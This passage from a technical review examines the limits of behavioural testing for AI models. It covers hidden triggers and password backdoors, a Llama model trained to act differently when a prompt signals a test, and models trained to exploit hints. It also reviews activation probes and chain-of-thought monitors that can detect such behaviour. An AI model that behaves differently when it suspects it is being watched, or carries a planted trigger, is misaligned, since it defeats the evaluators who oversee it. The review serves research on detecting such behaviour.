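Suppose triggers make up 1 in 100,000 test inputs but a tenth of inputs in actual use, and the unsafe model always fails on them. After 10,000 tests, Srivastava's lower bound on the expected error is 2.26 percentage points. Even if the evaluator sees no failures in those tests, the model could fail in 10% of uses.

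The theorem's bound can be large only when the tests differ from actual use. If the tests are a random sample of actual use, δ equals ε and the bound never exceeds about 0.09L/m, or 0.000009L for 10,000 tests. The theorem also requires the two models to behave identically on inputs that are not triggers, because any difference there would help the evaluator tell them apart. Srivastava acknowledges that the results concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary training produces models that switch behavior on triggers.

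### Choosing the tests

An adaptive evaluator can choose each input after seeing the replies to earlier ones. For this evaluator, Srivastava proves a lower bound of

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

on the worst-case expected error. The proof scatters the triggers over all possible inputs using a hash function, which assigns each input a random-looking number between 0 and 1. An input is a trigger if its number is below ε. Every new input then has the same chance of being a trigger, however cleverly the evaluator chooses it.

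This bound is much weaker than the passive one. In the same example it is 0.00000225, about ten thousand times smaller. On average, the scattered triggers are as rare in actual use as in testing, so missing them causes only a small error in the estimated loss. The theorem also does not cover triggers with a pattern that a search could exploit. An observer of the noisy parity machine, for example, can exploit its pattern by entering strings with a single 1.

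Srivastava's construction produces a large error even for an evaluator who chooses the tests, but it assumes that someone else knows the triggers. It uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. An input consists of two strings, and it is a trigger if applying the function to the second string gives the first. Whoever holds the key can make every input in actual use a trigger, while an evaluator without it has almost no chance of finding one in any realistic number of attempts.

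Cryptographers commonly assume that trapdoor functions exist, but no one has proved it. The more important assumption is that the evaluator cannot compute the function even in its easy direction. Otherwise, as Srivastava notes, the evaluator could construct a trigger by choosing any second string and computing the first from it.

Under that assumption, a secret password would work just as well, without any cryptography. There are about 2 × 10²⁸ passwords of 20 lower-case letters, so an evaluator with a billion prompts would almost certainly miss the right one. The result therefore describes deliberate sabotage, in which someone plants a trigger and later supplies it. It gives no reason to expect accidental failures to be this hard to find.

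### The sample size for internal probes

Srivastava also considers an evaluator with white-box access, who uses a probe on the model's activations to detect whether the switch is on. Let γ be the probe's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, so that a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. To estimate the average loss in actual use to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, the stated sample size is

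(18 / γ²r²) ln (12/η)

from actual use and the same number from testing. For a probe that is right 95% of the time in both directions, an error of 0.01 and η = 0.05, this comes to about 1.2 million inputs of each kind.

The comparison with black-box testing is uneven, because this evaluator gets a random sample of actual use and knows how accurate the probe is. If the evaluator can also score the model's replies in that sample, the probe is unnecessary, because averaging about 18,000 scores achieves the same accuracy.

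The proof also contains an error that matters when triggers are rare in testing. Suppose one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, and the model fails on every trigger and on no other input. With the 95% probe, about 98% of the alarms are then false. The paper's formula for correcting the loss estimate does not account for these false alarms, so it puts the loss on triggers at about 0.02 instead of 1. If half the inputs in actual use are triggers, the method estimates a loss of about 1%, but the true loss is 50%. The proof therefore does not establish the sample size. A correct formula would have to account for the frequency of triggers, and the evaluator would still need to see enough triggers to learn how the model behaves on them.

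### Models that agree on every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a similar conclusion without using the probability of missing a trigger. The theorem assumes that testing covers a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour can depend on clues that it is being tested, and that there are two models that behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test result can distinguish the two models.

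The theorem follows almost directly from its third assumption, which already supplies two models that the tests cannot separate. The paper's examples are therefore more informative than the theorem. In one, a simulated agent must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge always has guardrails in testing but has them only half the time in use. A careful agent avoids the lava everywhere, while a second agent takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the two agents failed at rates of 0.009% and 0.008%. Under the conditions of use, they failed at rates of 0.024% and 48.381%. Even ten runs under those conditions would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing the second agent.

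Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to print one label when the system prompt indicated a test and another when it indicated actual use. The model chose the intended label every time on new user prompts, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompt. A model can learn to behave differently in tests, though this one relied heavily on the exact wording of the cue. The experiment is not evidence that ordinary training would produce this difference, because the training here directly rewarded it.

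A further result in the paper limits how much behaviour can change between testing and use. Let V be the largest difference in the probability of any behaviour between the two. Let I be the mutual information, in nats, between everything the model can observe and whether it is in a test, assuming that tests and actual use are equally likely. Then

V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, a behaviour can be at most 10 percentage points more common in use than in testing. The bound rules nothing out once I reaches 0.5, and I can never exceed 0.693. The bound is also hard to use for rare failures. Limiting the difference to 1 in 1,000 requires I to be at most 0.0000005, so the tests would have to be almost perfect copies of ordinary use.

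### What a random sample of actual use guarantees

The simplest way to make tests resemble actual use is to sample them from actual use. If a model fails with probability p on each use, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or 2.996, so after zero failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. For 100 tests, the exact bound is 2.95%, compared with 3% from the approximation.

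The rule holds however the model works, even if it has a hidden switch, a secret password or any number of unseen states, because a trigger that is common in use will also be common in a random sample of use. The results of Srivastava and Santos-Grueiro do not contradict this, since their black-box evaluators do not have a random sample of use.

Its assumptions concern the sampling instead. The tests must be independent, so 100,000 messages from 1,000 conversations provide less evidence than 100,000 messages from separate conversations. The monitor must also recognise failures. If it catches only half of them, the upper bound rises to 6/n. Finally, the sample must represent the period the bound will apply to. For example, this month's logs would not contain a password that someone first uses next month. Srivastava notes that if the distributions of sampled and actual inputs differ by a total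 variation distance of τ, the error in the average loss can be as large as τL. With τ = 0.01, an evaluator could not guarantee a failure rate below 1% however many tests the model passed.

Even when all these conditions hold, a failure rate of 3/n can mean many failures. A sample of 100,000 uses with no failures gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000, which could mean up to 30,000 failures a day at a billion uses a day. The bound also applies only to the average rate across all uses, so a model could still fail every time for a group that accounts for one use in 100,000.

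Jones and colleagues try to forecast rare failures from smaller samples. For each prompt, they measure the probability of a harmful reply. They can calculate the probability of a particular reply from token probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it. They use the ten riskiest prompts in the sample to extrapolate how the highest risk grows with the number of prompts. In tests of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

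These forecasts assume that the sampled and future prompts come from the same distribution and that the extreme risks follow a regular pattern. They are not upper bounds, and across the sample sizes Jones and colleagues tried, they underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. If a model behaved dangerously only when a prompt contained a password, prompts without the password would give no warning, because their risks would be the same as in a safe model.

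The 3/n rule bounds how often a model fails, but it cannot show that the model lacks an ability. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains this in terms of the distinctions a model can draw between inputs. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must treat them alike, so it will fail a test that requires different replies. But a model that can tell them apart may also treat them alike and fail. Failing the test therefore does not show that a model is unable to draw the distinction, although passing can show that it does. If a strong model exactly imitates a weaker one, no behavioural test can distinguish the two, even with unlimited samples from every context.

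## Inferences from outputs checked against internal activations

Examining two models' internals may distinguish them when behavioural tests cannot. Researchers can work out from a model's outputs what its hidden computation should contain, then look for it in the activations. They can do this with open models and with small models they train for the purpose.

### How an ideal predictor updates its beliefs

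An early check of this kind concerned an ideal predictor's belief state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states that emits the letters A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

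An ideal predictor starts with a belief of one third in each state. If the first letter is A, its beliefs become 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Before using the next letter, it allows for a possible move, which changes them to 0.7725, 0.11375 and 0.11375. If the next letter is B, it multiplies each belief by the probability that the state emits a B:

0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.0579

0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.0967

0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.0085

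Dividing each product by their sum, 0.1632, gives the new beliefs: 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052.

The three beliefs always add up to one, so each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. The points for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. If the transformer tracks belief states, its activations should contain this pattern.

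Shai and colleagues looked for the fractal with a linear probe, which estimates each belief as a weighted sum of the activations, using weights fitted to examples. The probe reproduced the fractal from the last layer's 64 activations. The pattern emerged gradually during training and also appeared on data that the fit had not used. When they randomly reassigned the belief states to different strings, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

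The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that stored only next-letter probabilities would show the same pattern. In Mess3, the probability that the next letter is an A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in the first state, and the other letters follow the same rule. An observer with token probabilities could therefore calculate the belief state without examining the model's activations. For example, after a single A, the next letter is an A with probability 0.674, which implies a belief of 0.85 in the first state.

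A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ, gave a better test. Suppose one observer knows that the next bit is the first of a group, and another has just seen the first and is waiting for the second. Both give 0 and 1 equal probability, but once that bit arrives, only the second observer can predict the one after it. The transformer's activations differed between such cases. Distances between its internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, and distances between next-bit probabilities with an R² of 0.31.

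### When several generators fit the outputs

Hidden machines with the same outputs can have different belief states. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) tested whether networks represent the belief states of the smallest such machine. They allowed the machine to be a generalized HMM, whose states are lists of numbers that need not be probabilities, much like the states in the spectral algorithm of Hsu and colleagues. An ordinary HMM would need infinitely many states to generate one of their processes, but a generalized HMM needs only three numbers. The same three numbers can describe a quantum bit, though the networks are ordinary software.

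For three such processes, the angles between states in trained transformers and in an older recurrent design matched those in the smallest generator with an R² of at least 0.99. The match with an ordinary model that remembers the last three symbols was weaker, with an R² of 0.36 to 0.88. Networks with random weights did not show the predicted patterns.

However, a linear probe cannot distinguish between equivalent generators of the same minimal size. If an invertible matrix T connects two such machines, a belief state b in one corresponds to Tb in the other, so if a linear probe can decode one machine's belief states, a linear probe can also decode the other's. For example, the activations of a network that perfectly predicts the ion-channel record would not show which of the three equivalent rings describes the channel.

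Internal access can settle other questions that outputs leave open. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five independent processes into single tokens. An ideal predictor can keep one joint belief about all five, which takes 242 dimensions, or five separate beliefs, which take 10 in total. Both give exactly the same predictions. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, while the joint version would have needed 135. Wider networks with room for the joint version gave similar results.

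The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs no longer gave the best predictions. The networks still used about ten dimensions early in training, but at higher noise levels they later used more.

*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory from HMMs to agents that exchange symbols and update their beliefs from what they send and receive.

### Belief states in existing language models

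In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models without training them on the task. They gave each model 20,000 letters from one of 40 HMMs, 30 of which they designed for the study. Linear probes recovered the belief state with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. For two of the four HMM families, the activations contained clearly more information about beliefs than next-letter probabilities could explain.

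The language models' outputs did not reveal all the predictive information in their activations. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a model that uses only the last three to five letters. But for most combinations of HMM and language model, a readout from intermediate activations predicted better than the model's own output. This comparison favours the readout, because the researchers had fitted it to the true probabilities.

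Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use these beliefs. At the last ten letters, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief state with values for a different history. In the final third of the layers, this replacement moved the model's prediction towards the one appropriate for the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief did not. The effect might come only from the part of the belief that determines the next letter. It is still unknown whether the rest influences later predictions.

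### Markovian Circuit Tracing

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) applied stricter controls to small transformers. X replaced the design and main results after posting a first version in May 2026. The revised study uses three families of HMMs that share the same four hidden states and transition probabilities but differ in how clearly their six symbols reveal the state. X trained five transformers on each family until their average prediction error was within 0.02 nats per symbol of the ideal predictor's.

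X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched the clusters to the hidden states and counted the transitions between them. The table gives the relative entropy between the true and recovered transition probabilities, so lower is better.

| Source of the recovered transitions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| Untrained transformer | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
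| Shuffled states | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |

In the easy family, a transformer with random weights did almost as well as a trained one. Probes for the belief state had an R² of 0.925 on trained networks there, but nearly the same error on untrained ones, and a probe given only the last four symbols did slightly better than either. An untrained transformer already mixes recent symbols into its activations, and a probe can recover the belief state from those activations. Only the medium family showed a clear benefit from training.

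X also replaced an activation with the average for a chosen hidden state and compared the model's output with the symbol probabilities for that state. In the medium family, the relative entropy between the two fell from 0.385 to 0.188 with the average for the correct state and was 0.394 with the average for a wrong state. The easy family showed the same pattern. In the hard family, the correct and wrong averages gave almost identical results, 0.0223 and 0.0228.

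The hard family is a poor test of whether good predictors have recoverable states. Its symbols reveal so little that knowing the hidden state exactly would improve predictions by only about 0.019 nats over always predicting the overall symbol frequencies. A model that ignored the sequence would therefore meet the 0.02 standard.

### Hidden results behind a row of dots

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) studied text that, unlike the outputs in the experiments above, contains no information about the computation behind it. It reported that large models answer some questions better when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. Because the model does not choose the dots, they add room for parallel work but no opaque serial depth.

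The researchers decoded the intermediate results with a logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to activations from earlier layers to give each token a score. They subtracted the average across examples, summed the scores over layers and dots, and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then guessed the intermediate results from this list without seeing the question. The table gives the results for DeepSeek V3. The last two columns show how often the intermediate results were among the top two tokens or Claude's top two guesses, for questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

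| Task | Accuracy without filler | Accuracy with filler | Decoded without a judge | Decoded with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to a fact, such as Mozart's age at death | 54% | 72% | 85% | 94% |
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% | 24% | 35% | 82% |
| Find a letter in a name that the question only describes | 61% | 70% | 67% | 93% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% | 61% | 82% | 83% |

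A second model, Kimi K2, gained between 6 and 18 percentage points from filler on the last three tasks.

When Brauer and colleagues replaced both true numbers on the list with random ones in the two-fact task, the judge still recovered both for 39% of the DeepSeek examples, presumably from related words such as the names of elements. The figures without a judge therefore better measure how directly the activations reveal the values.

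To test whether the model used what the dots encoded, the researchers copied the stored activations at 100 dots from one question into another. In the one-fact task, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the two-fact task with 50 dots, copying only the 12 positions where a number was easiest to decode produced 93% of the effect of copying all 50.

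Each intermediate result in the tasks could be named with a single word or number, and nobody had trained the models to hide these results. The logit lens cannot detect information that the output matrix does not map to recognisable tokens. Brauer and colleagues expect goals and intentions to be harder to decode than numbers, and do not claim the method would work on a model that hides its computation.

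### Asking a model about its own computation

A monitor without access to activations could ask the model what happened inside it. In August 2026, Ferrara tested this on eight open-weight models in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*. Ferrara altered some of a model's activations as it processed a benchmark question, then asked the model whether its computation had changed. In matched sham runs, Ferrara asked this without altering anything.

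Ferrara measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sham run, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. Over 11,216 pairs of runs on the two models that Ferrara studied most closely, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007. A smaller test of all eight models also found no overall ability to detect the changes, but its results for individual models were too noisy to interpret.

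The activations contained information about whether a run had been altered. On new examples, a linear probe detected altered runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 75% in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Some success was expected because the probe read the layer that Ferrara had just altered. Probes at later layers, including the last one tested in Mistral, made no errors on 48 held-out examples, which is stronger evidence.

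Qwen's yes-or-no answer never varied, but its stated confidence was lower after a real change and distinguished real changes from sham ones with an AUROC of 0.647. A version of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report these changes correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs. Models of this size can learn to report such changes but do not by default. This may not hold for larger models, since Ferrara cites earlier work by Lindsey in which a large model sometimes noticed, and occasionally named, a concept inserted into its activations.

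### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that a quantity can be calculated from the activations, but the network itself need not have calculated it, as the untrained transformers show.

Linear probes reduce this problem because they can do little calculation of their own. For example, the outputs of the noisy parity machine do not reveal whether it counts along the way or only at the end. No weighted sum of 50 stored bits reveals whether they contain an odd number of 1s, so if a linear probe could read from a network halfway through the string whether the count so far was odd, that would be strong evidence that the network had already calculated it. The same result from a more powerful probe would be weaker evidence, because the probe might do the counting itself.

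Failing to find a quantity in the activations is also only weak evidence that it is absent. For the process with two random bits and a third that depends on them, Shai and colleagues could recover the belief states from all the layers together but not from any single layer. They also cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

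Interventions provide better evidence than probing alone that a model uses what a probe finds. The most convincing interventions insert activations from another real input, since artificial values can push a network into states it never normally reaches. They also need a control that inserts the wrong value. X swapped activations between sequences. In the easy family, inserting activations from a sequence in a different hidden state changed the output by 0.236 nats, compared with 0.009 nats when the hidden state was the same.

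Even then, a lack of effect does not prove that the model ignores the information. When Balcells and colleagues changed beliefs in early layers, later layers often restored the original prediction.

### Measuring the gap

A fair comparison of output-based and activation-based monitors should test both on the same examples, with a known truth for each. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, did this with small models they had trained to exploit hints. They asked each question with and without a hint that gave the correct answer. A model counted as relying on the hint only if adding it changed the model's answer to the hinted one. The monitors saw only the run with the hint and had to judge whether the model had relied on it.

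A probe on the activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor. On mathematics problems, monitors that read the written reasoning could match it, because an answer taken from a hint often did not fit that reasoning. The written reasoning was less helpful on general-knowledge questions, because many lines of reasoning can support the same answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) also found that the gap depends on the task. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, probes predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS much earlier than a monitor reading the reasoning could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the probes and the monitor improved at similar rates.

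*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) derives a limit on how much accuracy an ideal monitor can gain from seeing activations as well as text. A simple limit of this kind is √(I/2), where I is the mutual information in nats between the activations and the behaviour of interest, given the prompt and text. If I is 0.02, activations can add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. But I is zero for an observer who has the weights and the full text, since these determine the activations. When the full text is visible, any difference in accuracy between real monitors that see activations and those that see only text therefore reflects what they know about the model and how much they can compute.

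Hidden Markov models (HMMs) would allow a more exact measurement, because the experimenter can calculate the true belief state after every string. One observer would estimate that state from the trained network's token probabilities after several chosen continuations. Another would estimate it with a probe on the network's activations, using the same number of labelled examples. Repeating the probe test on an untrained network would show how much of the probe's success came from the input alone. Giving the first observer sampled text instead of token probabilities would show how much of the gap between the two observers is due to the kind of output access.

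If the probe did better than an observer who sees only outputs, swapping activations would test whether the model uses the additional information. Any information that affects the model's behaviour must change the probability of some continuation, so an observer who could try every continuation would eventually detect it. But if the information affects outputs only when the text includes a secret password, that observer would almost certainly miss it in practice, while the probe could find it in one pass.
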